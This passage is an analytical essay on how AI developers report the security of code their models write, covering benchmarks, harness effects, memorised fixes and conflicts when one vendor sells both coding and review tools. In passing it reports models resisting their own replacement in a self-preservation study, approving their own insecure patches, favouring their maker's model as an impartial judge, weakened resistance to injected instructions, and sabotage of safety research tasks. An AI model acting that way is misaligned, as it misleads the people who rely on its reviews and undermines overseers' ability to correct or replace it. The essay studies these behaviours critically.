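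The test under the card's heading "Secure and defensive coding" measures how often Anthropic's safety classifiers block harmless requests. Anthropic sampled real sessions on security topics from two older models and had an AI model pick out the purely defensive ones. Opus 5's classifiers blocked this kind of work much less often than Fable 5's. Less blocking helps a programmer who wants Claude to patch a flaw, but the test doesn't show whether Claude's own code has flaws, although the heading suggests it would. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 has the same heading in its cybersecurity chapter, again alongside tests of attacking skill.

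OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers hacking puzzles, break-ins to web applications and a multi-day search for flaws in widely used software. Its closest test to everyday programming checks whether the agent overwrites a user's changes, which concerns the agent's conduct and not the code it writes. Publicity for newer models had a similar emphasis. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gave Astra's scores on two tests of attacks, ExploitBench (100%) and ExploitGym (42.4%). When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, in November, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 had blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests.

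One innocent explanation for the gap is that developers use system cards partly to justify releasing a model under their own rules about severe risks. OpenAI's rules, for example, set a threshold based on whether a model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a habit of writing unsafe SQL queries falls far below it. High scores on attack tests can also hurt a developer as well as help it, because they can oblige it to add safeguards that annoy customers.

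But this explains only part of the omission, because the cards also report many results unrelated to severe risks. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes scores for reading charts, answering office questions and doing legal work. A card with room for those scores also has room for a test of whether the model writes secure code. Meta published such a test, CyberSecEval, in 2023.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: a large gain and a small one

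OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of its three GPT-5.6 models, as its "strongest cybersecurity model yet". Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* compares OpenAI's results with Veracode's own. OpenAI reported that scores on SEC-Bench Pro rose from 45.8% for GPT-5.5 to 71.2% for Sol. On Veracode's test of generated code, the score rose from 68% to 70%.

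SEC-Bench Pro contains 183 flaws from V8 and its Firefox counterpart. The agent gets an old, vulnerable version of the source code and a broad description of the type of flaw, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. OpenAI's graders then try the input on the vulnerable version, on a version with that flaw fixed and on the latest version, to check that the agent hasn't found a different crash.

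Veracode's test has 80 tasks, so two percentage points equal about two tasks. Python's score rose by 15 points, which is only three of its 20 tasks, so the combined score for the other three languages must have fallen slightly. Veracode warns against reading the Python result as a general improvement, and the same caution applies to the overall score.

The tests measure different skills. On SEC-Bench Pro, the model is told that there is a flaw and works only on finding it. On Veracode's test, it has to write safe code when the prompt doesn't mention security. As Veracode points out, a model can explain why SQL queries need placeholders and still leave them out by default.

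The size of OpenAI's reported gain also depends on the baseline. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* covers an earlier OpenAI announcement that gave GPT-5.5 a score of 63.1% on SEC-Bench Pro, not 45.8%. Against that score, Sol's gain would be 8 points instead of 25. Both GPT-5.5 figures may well be right, because the settings probably differed between the two runs. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card that scores on this test depend on how much text the model may produce while it works, and that it used the May version of the benchmark.

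### Fable 5 and the Agent Security League

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement of 9 June, called Fable 5 "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks" and praised its software engineering. Compagna's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), published one day later, reported that when the model ran in Claude Code, 59.8% of its solutions worked and only 19.0% both worked and were secure. Compagna also noted that the cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's launch graph mostly measured skill at attacking.

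Compagna's figures come from the Agent Security League, a public ranking run by Endor Labs. It extends the SusVibes benchmark, in which an agent rewrites a deleted feature that once had a security flaw. Hidden tests then check whether the flaw is back. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* describes 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects, covering 77 weakness classes. Endor tells the agent to follow good security practice but doesn't mention that the missing code once had a flaw. Each combination of model and harness attempts each task once, and a solution counts as secure only if it also works.

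One task comes from html-sanitizer, a library that removes dangerous markup from web pages. The old version cleaned the text before converting unusual characters into ordinary ones. An attacker could write a script tag in full-width characters, which look like wide versions of normal letters and brackets. The cleaning step treated them as harmless text, and the conversion step turned them into a working script tag. The fix is to convert before cleaning. Endor deleted the whole cleaning function, about 300 lines, and the agent had to rewrite it. A function with the steps in the wrong order would still clean ordinary pages correctly.

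Endor made two scoring changes that affect the results a lot. It doesn't give credit for a fix that the agent copied or that the model recalled from its training data, and it leaves out tasks whose security tests would fail almost any safe solution except the original fix. Endor's percentages imply that it leaves out 21 of the 200 tasks, so Fable 5's 19.0% means 34 of 179 tasks.

Every task in the League is a place where experienced programmers once made a security mistake, so the flaw rate should be much higher than in ordinary code. The League is better for comparing models or for seeing how often working code is insecure in difficult places. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that 67 of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions were secure.

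Endor Labs sells security software, and on the ranking's page it advertises one of its products, AURI, as the security layer that coding agents lack. Endor also has business ties to some of the companies whose products it ranks. It integrates its software with OpenAI's Daybreak Defense Factory, a system for finding and fixing flaws, and it has promoted joint work with the company behind Cursor, a code editor with its own AI agent. The ranking doesn't obviously favour these companies, since Claude Code took first place in September.

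The League gives a second outside result for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.5 solved 22.4% of the tasks securely and Sol solved 20.1%, a difference of four tasks, which is too small to show a decline. The share of working solutions rose from 62.6% to 67.6%. Two outside tests with quite different methods thus found little or no improvement in security from the older to the newer model, although attacking scores had risen by about 25 points.

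*GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reported that Astra solved 34.1% of the tasks securely, 14 percentage points more than Sol. Astra also scored much higher than Sol on ExploitBench. Skill at writing secure code and skill at exploiting vulnerabilities may well improve together over the long run, but buyers can't assume that a release that is much better at one is also much better at the other.

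### How the harness changes the result

Endor ranked Fable 5 in the middle of the table, then put it at the top a week later after running the same model in Cursor instead of Claude Code. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reported that 72.6% of the solutions worked and 29% were also secure.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Cursor securely solved 25 tasks that Claude Code did not, and the totals imply that the reverse was true of 7. If the two harnesses were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about 1 in 500 comparisons. In 13 of the 25 tasks that only Cursor solved securely, Claude Code wrote a working solution that left the flaw open.

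A task from LangChain, a popular library for building AI applications, shows how a harness can make that difference. The library stores files in a folder and must stop users from reaching anything outside it. In Claude Code, Fable 5's first draft checked every path, including the one for listing files. The harness rejected the edit under a rule meant to prevent careless changes, because the model hadn't yet opened the file it was changing. When Fable 5 rewrote the code, it left out the check on listing. In Cursor, the final code kept that check.

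Other differences between the two tests make it hard to say how much of the gap came from the harness. In Claude Code, 15 runs exceeded a 40-minute limit. Cursor served a mixture of two versions of Fable 5, one that reasoned at length before answering and one that didn't. Compagna saw no sign that Opus 4.8 had replaced Fable 5 on some prompts in Cursor, but couldn't rule it out. Any such replacement probably didn't raise the score, because Opus 4.8 alone had scored only 20.7% in Cursor.

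Cursor usually does better than the other harness, but when Endor Labs tested another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5, so many Cursor runs timed out that Cursor did worse.

Anthropic and a critic could therefore have truthfully quoted 29% and 19% for the same model in the same month. There is no single correct harness, because buyers use both and each will want to know how the model performs in the one they have.

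### Should a remembered fix count?

Memorisation affects the scores even more. In one of Fable 5's solutions, 34 lines matched the real fix character for character, including its odd comments. In another, the model cited the historical flaw's official number, which appeared nowhere in the task or the project. Endor's software flags suspicious solutions like these, and an AI model then classifies each one as cheating or not.

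*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives Anthropic's scores with and without these solutions. When Endor removes a solution, it counts the task as a failure. The last column below shows the scores if those tasks were dropped from the count instead. Endor doesn't report these scores. They are calculated from its percentages, assuming that the dropped tasks are the ones where Endor removed a working solution.

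| Secure and working | Remembered fixes count as passes | Remembered fixes count as failures | Tasks with remembered fixes dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 46.4% | 32.4% | 39.7% |
| Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 41.3% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 34.1% | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| Fable 5 (Claude Code) | 31.8% | 19.6% | 23.5% |

Opus 5 comes first under one rule and third under another, and it practically ties with Fable 5.1 under the last. (Fable 5's 19.6% is one task higher than the 19.0% that Endor first published.)

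Each rule is defensible, but dropping the tasks a model solved from memory seems the fairest way to estimate how it would do on new code. The drawback is that each model is judged on a slightly different set. Counting those tasks as passes is reasonable in that a customer who gets a secure solution may not care whether the model remembered it. But most customers want new code, which has no published fix to remember, so a pass from memory predicts very little for them. Counting the tasks as failures is too harsh, because the model might have solved them without remembering anything.

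Endor's chosen rule gives the lowest scores of the three, which suits its business. But Endor also published the figures it would need to hide to mislead anyone, and the last column of the table can't be calculated without them.

Whether Endor fails or drops tasks when a model has memorized the fix matters most for the newest result. In November, Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reported that Fable 5.2 was no more secure than Fable 5.1, whose score by then was also 36.9% after losing one task. Endor had counted 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions as failures because the model had memorized the fix, compared with 17 for Fable 5.1. If Endor had dropped those tasks instead, Fable 5.2 would have scored between 48% and 57%, depending on how many of the 63 were among the 21 tasks that Endor already leaves out. Fable 5.1 would have scored about 40%.

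So the same run supports both "no more secure" and "much more secure". The second reading may be too generous, since the tasks whose fixes Fable 5.2 remembered could have been harder than the rest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertised the model as a new high point in coding, but Endor's figures alone don't show whether the security of its code lagged behind.

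Even with the rule fixed, the top four models scored close together. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 each solved 66 of the 179 tasks, Astra solved 61 and Opus 5 solved 58. Each model tried each task only once, so a score of 37% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and the order of these four could easily change if Endor ran the tests again. The check for memorized fixes is also uncertain, because it could miss a model that remembered the idea of a fix but wrote it in its own words. None of Astra's 16 suspicious solutions was confirmed as copied, which is good evidence that it copied less but doesn't prove that it remembered nothing.

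### Outsiders can't check many of the results

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, looked at how developers present their results. It compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results, because some depended on Anthropic's internal tools or very large computing budgets and others on versions of the model that the public couldn't use.

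The later card for Opus 5 has the same problem. Anthropic built one of the five attack tests in-house and ran all five with the safety classifiers switched off. Outsiders with ordinary access to Opus 5 would get lower scores because the classifiers would be on. Switching them off is a reasonable way to find out what the model could do if misused, but readers have to take Anthropic's word for the results. On ExploitGym, Opus 5 itself judged whether its successful attacks had used the intended flaw.

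Public benchmarks don't guarantee comparable results either. Anthropic and OpenAI both report the share of ExploitBench's attack steps that a model completed. OpenAI credits a step if the model completed it in any of five attempts, while Anthropic uses three attempts chosen at random. More attempts can only raise the score, so a buyer who compared the two percentages directly would favor OpenAI's model. Both companies explain their method in the card, but a chart that shows only the percentages would omit it.

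Simula's other main complaint is that the card reported setbacks quietly, under reassuring headlines. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic disclosed all of this in the card, but Simula's researchers saw it as the clearest case of a model looking better than the evidence supported. They found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

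In a small example from the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI writes that Sol "remains strong" at not overwriting users' data, although its score fell from 0.88 to 0.83. (Sol matched GPT-5.5 on a second measure, which also required it to finish the task.) But developers do report some setbacks prominently. OpenAI discloses in the first point of the same card's introduction that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things the user hadn't asked for. Anthropic likewise admits in its summary for Fable 5.1 that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Simula itself credits Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about how its models compare with theirs.

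Simula reviewed documents and didn't test any models. The setbacks it describes are unrelated to flaws in generated code, for which the cards report no results. Its findings are relevant here because they show how a developer can disclose a bad result and still leave most readers with a good impression.

Anthropic is much more open about flaws in other people's code. It keeps a public ledger of the ones its models have found. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic says that one model, Mythos Preview, has identified more than 10,000 serious flaws. Each ledger entry helps the people who maintain the software and also advertises the model.

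A list of the flaws in code that Claude writes would be harder to keep, because a model produces a recurring flaw in only some of its answers. A developer could still list each recurring flaw with its programming language, weakness class, frequency and the model version that reduced it. Outside testers Veracode and Endor already estimate such frequencies, but no developer seems to publish a list like this.

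### What a fair comparison would need

The outside results give no reason to doubt OpenAI's or Anthropic's numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol can be far better than its predecessor at finding flaws in a browser but hardly better at avoiding them in a login page. Fable 5 can lead on most benchmarks and still leave old flaws open in two-thirds of its working solutions. Compared with the outside results, the developers' reports show that they chose the tests on which their models had improved most and left out a weaker area that matters to anyone who uses the code. They may have done so because of their risk rules or because nobody in the company ran the other kind of test, but either way readers can't learn about the weakness from those reports.

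To find out whether developers also report higher scores on the same test, a developer and an outsider would have to run it under the same conditions, including the harness version, time limits and classifiers. They would need to agree beforehand on the number of runs and how to treat memorized fixes, then publish every solution so that each could grade the other's.

New tasks would mostly solve the problem of models remembering fixes from their training data. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's training data ends in June 2026, so it is very unlikely to include a task built from a fix that first appeared that August. Such tasks go out of date with each new model, so someone would have to keep making them.

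The number of runs matters because scores vary by chance. If a model solves about 37% of the tasks and each side runs 179 tasks three times, chance alone will rarely separate their scores by more than six points. That is just about enough to detect a developer's average gain of 5.8 points from publishing the best of five tests in the earlier example. The real margin would be somewhat smaller because both sides would use the same tasks.

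Endor's full run of Fable 5.1 cost $672 in model fees. Three runs would cost each side about $2,000, and someone would also have to build and check the tasks. If developers' scores were still higher across several models, that would be evidence of bias. If they weren't, developers could answer their critics much better than they can now.

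## When one company sells both the code writer and the code reviewer

A customer who doubts a developer's published scores can still check each piece of generated code before using it, and developers now sell tools for that too. A developer's review tool could miss flaws in code written by the developer's own model for several reasons. The company might earn more from a tool that reassures customers than from one that exposes its model's mistakes. The model might rate its own code too favourably, a tendency called self-preference. Even without that bias, it might miss a flaw for the same reason it wrote it. Buying the review tool from another company addresses the commercial conflict, but that company's model may well miss the same flaws.

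### From finding flaws to approving changes

In February 2026, Anthropic released a limited preview of Claude Code Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches for people to review (Anthropic, *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders*, 2026). Anthropic has since renamed it Claude Security and opened a public beta to all Enterprise customers (Techzine, *Anthropic Claude Security available to all Enterprise customers*). Scans now run on Claude Mythos, which Anthropic's *Claude Security* calls the company's most capable model for security work, and a person must approve every patch. Since October, the tool has also rescanned code as it changes and reopened a finding if the flaw comes back (Pogorelec, *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code*, 2026). In December, Anthropic brought it into GitHub Actions, which runs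 automatic checks on proposed changes (Smith, *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*, 2026).

OpenAI tested a similar agent, Aardvark, with a few customers in 2025 and released it as Codex Security in March 2026. Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026) explains that the agent tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and writes attacks to confirm them. Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent that finds and patches flaws, in October 2025. Two months later Cursor, whose editor offers models from several developers as well as its own, bought the code-review company Graphite.

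Anthropic went further in November 2026 with Claude Ship, a set of agents that can take a change from review to approval. One agent reviews pull requests and another fixes the problems that reviewers raise. A third, Claude Approvals, can approve routine changes without a person if the customer's written policy allows it, so Claude can now write, review, fix and approve the same change. Anthropic advises most customers to start Claude Approvals in observe-only mode (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*).

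*Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (KIberblick, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that thousands of organisations have found over a million flaws with Claude Security since April. According to The Hacker News (2026), Codex Security scanned 1.2 million commits (saved changes to a project) in 30 days and reported 792 critical flaws and 10,561 high-severity ones. Neither set of figures shows how many flaws the tool missed, or how many of those it found were in code written by the developer's own model. Both tools double-check their findings before reporting them, which reduces false alarms but can't catch flaws that the model missed in the first place.

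### What the seller gains from a review

De Moura's objection to a vendor that supplies both the AI and the verification applies to these products. A company that sells only a scanner gains from every flaw it finds, but one that also sells the code writer gains less, because each flaw shows that the scanner works and may also suggest that the writer is unreliable. If Forrester is right that Anthropic released its tool to reduce distrust of generated code, Anthropic would benefit most from a tool that finds enough flaws to seem worth buying but not so many that customers begin to doubt Claude's code.

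A product team could drift towards this without intending to. Somebody has to decide how confident the tool must be before it raises an alarm. Customers complain about false alarms straight away but may never learn about a missed flaw, so their complaints will tend to push the threshold up. Scanner companies feel the same pressure, but a developer has another reason not to resist it. No public evidence shows that Anthropic or OpenAI has tuned a review tool to spare its own model.

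Selling both products could also weaken a developer's incentive to improve the code writer, because customers would need fewer reviews if it stopped producing flaws. OpenAI says that coding agents have made security review "an increasingly critical bottleneck", and it sells both the agents and a tool to relieve it. Competition limits how far a developer can take advantage of this, provided customers can tell which rival's model writes safer code and switch to it.

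On the other hand, a developer that runs reviews can learn which flaws its model keeps writing and retrain the model to avoid them, if its contracts allow it to use the data. A separate scanner company could only report the flaws. Customers could see whether a developer's model was improving this way if developers published the number of flaws per thousand lines in code written by their own model, by rival models and by people. Agents often leave a signature on their changes, so developers should be able to estimate these rates at least roughly.

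The evidence that Anthropic offers for Claude Ship is about speed and reliability. On the team that builds Claude Code, where Claude writes most of the code, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026. The share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026). If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes would still have risen by 20%. Reverts are also a poor measure of security, because a team undoes a change when it notices a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. (Anthropic does warn that Claude Ship may miss security flaws.)

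### Judging code it has just written

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether models judge code more leniently after writing it. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. In earlier experiments, models choosing between several answers tended to prefer their own, which could be reasonable if those answers were better. The researchers avoided this problem by keeping the code the same and changing only how it reached the model.

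Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were asked to write patches for real problems from public software projects. Each model then rated a patch either in the same reply that contained it, in the next turn of that conversation, or in a new conversation where the user supplied the patch.

For the security test, the researchers planted fake maintainer comments in the projects to encourage unsafe code, such as code vulnerable to SQL injection. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed this advice, so a reviewer should have rejected all of them. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as their own earlier work as when it was presented in a new conversation.

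A second test used ordinary patches, which either passed or failed the project's own tests. In a new conversation, GPT-5 would rate a randomly chosen passing patch above a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when it had written the patches in the previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated them in the same reply. The drop came mostly from inflated ratings for failing patches. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently help.

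When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the figure stayed at 99% even when the researchers presented the patches as Sonnet's own earlier answers. A developer that tests its review tool on a fixed collection of other people's code could therefore report an excellent score that doesn't hold when the model reviews its own work.

In these experiments, the remedy for this bias was simple, because the model judged its own code well when it saw the code in a new conversation. Customers should therefore ask whether a review tool starts a new conversation or continues the one that produced the code, since continuing can be cheaper. However, the study used short, simple prompts and its newest model was GPT-5, so the size of the effect in current agents' long sessions is unknown.

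### Being told who wrote the code

Telling a model that it wrote a patch had little effect on how it rated the patch. Khullar and colleagues showed models identical insecure patches in new conversations and said that the model itself had written them, said that another model had, or did not name an author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten between these conditions.

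*The Quiet Bundling* found much the same with Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, and GPT-5.3, running in Codex. Each graded 25 pieces of Python code of varying quality, randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Neither agent meaningfully favoured code attributed to its own company's product. Both gave slightly higher grades to code attributed to a human.

The difference between telling a model that it wrote the code and having it actually write the code probably comes from how the conversation is laid out. A language model chooses each word based on the text so far. The sentence "you wrote this" adds one claim to that text, but the code still appears as something a user submitted for review. When the model wrote the code earlier in the conversation, the code is part of the model's own replies. Developers train models to be coherent, and harsh criticism would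 contradict what the model has just presented as a solution. Khullar and colleagues compare this to people who stick with a decision because they made it. Layout can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet judged GPT-5's patches well in the same position. Models probably also recognise their own work in some way. Nobody has yet identified the mechanism.

*The Quiet Bundling* found that labels hardly mattered, but that agents showed strong favouritism when choosing which model to use. Each agent had to appoint a model for 30 tasks that needed an impartial evaluator, such as certifying an election or judging clinical trial results. Given a free choice, Codex and Claude Code almost always chose their own company's model. When the prompt recommended a rival, Codex usually followed the recommendation, but Claude Code still appointed Claude 92% of the time. Without the Claude Code harness, the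 same Claude model did so 7% of the time.

The agents made a similar choice when they wrote programs that needed to call an AI model. Claude Code chose Anthropic's software kit in more than 80% of runs, and in 88% when the prompt described OpenAI's as faster and better documented. Without the harness, those figures were 22% and 16%. Claude Code's list of skills includes one for working with Anthropic's kit, and the model's written reasoning cited that skill as a reason for choosing Anthropic. The skill's description only covers when to use it, so Anthropic may not have intended this effect. The researchers found no equally clear explanation for the choice of judge.

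None of the situations involved reviewing code, but a programmer might well ask Claude Code to set up an automatic review of every change without specifying a model. These results suggest it would choose Claude. Customers who want a different reviewer should name it themselves and check the configuration. Evaluators should test the whole product, because testing the model alone would have missed nearly all of this favouritism.

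Models can also change their judgement when their role gives them a stake in the outcome. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the same performance figures for an existing AI system and a slightly better replacement. Each model played the existing system in one run and the replacement in another. Most of the models contradicted themselves in over 40% of cases, recommending against the upgrade in one role and for it in the other. The rate was only 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the bias isn't inevitable. Some models may have just been acting out the role they were given, but a harness also gives its model a role, so the same could happen there.

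### Missing the same flaws

A new conversation and a neutral harness don't help if the model can't detect the flaw. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026), in *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, had four models write short C programs, judge one another's work and repair it. The models were two sizes of Llama 3, Gemma and Mixtral, all small or old by current standards. All four produced a program that compiled for 89 tasks, giving 356 programs. The researchers tested these programs for correctness and used Infer, Meta's static analysis tool, to find memory errors and similar flaws. They then had the models look for the same flaws without telling them which model had written each program.

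The published results, added together, show no favouritism. The models detected 11 of the 25 flaws in their own programs (44%) and 32 of the 75 in the others' (43%). But they were poor reviewers of anyone's code. The larger Llama model, which wrote the most correct programs, detected only 5 of the 25 flaws that Infer had found across all the programs. Gemma detected 23, but only by flagging most of the code it reviewed.

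The models also tended to fail on the same tasks. All four wrote incorrect programs for 19 of the 89 tasks, when only about three such tasks would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Some tasks were presumably harder than others, but a reviewer faces that difficulty too. Security flaws overlapped less. The 28 unsafe programs came from 16 tasks, compared with about 25 if the mistakes had been independent, and on every task at least one model wrote a program in which Infer found no flaws. A different model might therefore have helped with any of these flaws, although writing a safe program is easier than noticing what is wrong with someone else's.

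Larger comparisons suggest that switching to another company's model only partly solves the problem. In 2025, Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Human programmers also make overlapping mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

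PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security testing, argues from Anthropic's own work on teams of agents that running more copies of one model may add little, because the agents agree too easily, fail to share decisive evidence and can repeat one mistake many times.

A model that reviews its own code also faces flaws that are unusually hard for it to find, because it has already avoided those it reliably recognises and left those it tends to overlook. The repair experiments in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) fit this explanation. Models fixed 77% of the flaws they received, and the types they found hardest to fix were hard for the same reason that models write them. Some failed repairs would also fool a simple scanner. One replaced an outdated method of scrambling passwords with plain-text storage, which removed the pattern a scanner detects but made the code no safer.

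### How much a review step helps

Many flaws don't come from ignorance, though, and a second look can catch some of those. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks from CyberSecEval and SusVibes. Checkmarx paid for this study but says it didn't influence it. The company sells code checks, so it benefits from the finding that generated code needs more checking.

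Lagonsin reports that the models solved 83–95% of the tasks, but only 24–36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was meant to elicit. Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security* instead gives 24–36% as the secure share of the working code, which would be about 20–34% of all answers. Models could often name the right defence when asked. In several cases, a model described the exact defence in its plan and then left it out of the code.

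Kabanov tried several remedies on the tasks from real projects. Telling the model to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 percentage points. Telling it to reason harder halved the number of working solutions without making the code more secure. Having it first list what an attacker might try (a threat model) raised the share of answers that were both secure and working to 43–49%. A security review of the finished code raised it to 47–56%.

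The threat model therefore accounted for most of the improvement. The review added only about 4 to 7 points, based on the ends of the ranges. That may understate how much a review can help, because the threat model had already prevented some of the flaws that a review would have caught. Lagonsin doesn't report which model did the reviewing, so the result can't show whether a different one would have done better.

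The two extra steps made each task four to five times as expensive. Using the midpoints of these ranges, each additional secure solution cost about as much as 16 ordinary attempts. Endor Labs paid just over $3 per task to test Fable 5.1, and at that price each additional secure solution would cost a little over $50. For code that handles customers' data, this is cheap compared with a break-in. The extra steps also let a developer earn several times as much from a customer who pays for checks as from one who pays only for code, even though the customer still gets a flawed or broken result about half the time.

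Finding the flaw seems to be harder than fixing it. When Dolcetti and colleagues gave their models Infer's reports, the models removed 77% of the reported flaws, and only one of the 39 remaining reports was a real flaw. *SecReason* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's draft code against a set of rules while the model is still reasoning, and prompts it to repair whatever the rules flag. On tasks where the unassisted model had written flawed code, the share of secure and working code rose from under 15% to between 73% and 98%. The rules were calibrated on a collection of code, so results on unfamiliar projects would probably be lower. But in both cases, the model could repair the flaw once another tool had pointed it out.

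### Choosing a different reviewer

How much a second review helps depends on which flaws it misses, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's code contains 100 flaws, 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar. The developer's own review tool catches 90% of the familiar flaws and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, for a total of 60, so 40 remain. The customer then buys a second review that would also catch 60 of the original 100.

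| What the second reviewer is good at | Flaws left after both reviews |
|---|---|
| Catches exactly the same flaws | 40 |
| Strong and weak on the same types, but chance decides which flaws of each type it catches | 25 |
| Equally good at every type | 16 |
| Strong on the types where the first is weak, and weak where the first is strong | 7 |

A second run of the same tool would probably leave between 25 and 40 flaws, since a model's answers vary from run to run. Another company's model might leave only slightly fewer than 25 if both companies trained on similar code. To get down to 7, the customer needs a reviewer with different strengths. A different method, such as static analysis or running attacks, may provide those more reliably than another company's model.

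A product's name doesn't reliably show which model it uses. A customer can use Cursor to write code with Claude and review it with GPT-6, getting two models from one seller. Another customer might buy a review tool from an independent company and later discover that it runs on Claude. Buyers need to ask which model does the review as well as who sells it.

A rival developer has no reason to overlook flaws in Claude's code and would be glad to show that they exist. Its tool could therefore raise more false alarms, but customers can often check a reported flaw by trying the attack. They can often do the same when a developer's tool reports flaws in code written by that developer's own model, so such a tool is worth using for what it finds, especially for customers who would otherwise have no review.

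When Claude Ship reports no flaws, the customer still has to take that on trust. It could fail to report flaws because of the developer's commercial interest, the model's leniency towards its own work, or blind spots shared by the writer and the reviewer. It is therefore reasonable to let Claude Ship block a change that Claude wrote, but riskier to let it approve one alone. For any change to logins, payments or stored personal data, a customer's approval policy could also require approval from a person or a tool that doesn't run on Claude.

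## What other industries show about who pays the evaluator

An outside check of a model's code is only useful if the result doesn't depend on who hired the checker. Nobody has run the matched comparison needed to measure this for generated code. In other industries, researchers have found that evaluations usually favoured whoever chose and paid the evaluator, though the size of the effect varies widely. When bond issuers began paying one credit-rating agency, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a category, while pollution auditors in India wrongly passed more than a quarter of their readings. Payment seems to matter most where nobody re-checks the evaluator's work.

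### Security certificates for software

The closest precedent is Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and payment terminals. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) traces it back to a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense. That report called for experts to test each system on behalf of the agency responsible for it, and the National Security Agency did the testing under the scheme that followed. Under Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, so the vendor has a reason to look for a lenient one.

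As a safeguard against this, a government body licenses the laboratories and reads the laboratory's report before granting each certificate. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business by being strict.

One of their examples is the Ingenico i3300, a card terminal that vendors advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The standard required terminals to resist or detect devices that record customers' PINs, but a criminal could cut a small hole in this one and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs unencrypted. The researchers couldn't find out which laboratory had evaluated it or get a copy of the report. It later emerged that a licensed laboratory had done the work but no government certifier had taken part. The British banks' association called such terminals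 "evaluated" rather than "certified", a distinction few shopkeepers would notice.

Another example, the IBM 4758, shows how much depends on what the evaluation covers. Banks used this device to guard their encryption keys. Its hardware had the highest rating under a related US standard, FIPS-140, but the evaluation left out the software that controlled how the keys could leave the device. That software would export a bank's strong 112-bit keys only if they were encrypted with another, unguessable 112-bit key. But a 112-bit key was made of two 56-bit halves, and the software didn't check that the halves belonged together. An attacker could have the device make two weak 56-bit keys, find each by trying every possibility, and join them into a "strong" key. Finding both took at most 2 × 2⁵⁶ guesses, or about two days in 2001, instead of 2¹¹² guesses. The attacker could then export the bank's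 keys encrypted with the joined key and decrypt them.

These cases show that evaluated products can fail badly, but they don't measure the effect of payment, because nobody sent the same product to both a laboratory the vendor chose and an assigned one. A laboratory with no stake in the result would also have missed the IBM flaw if its instructions had excluded the software. The cases support publishing the full report, with the laboratory's name and what the evaluation left out. Murdoch and colleagues also suggest that manufacturers perhaps shouldn't be free to choose the laboratory when other people must rely on the certificate.

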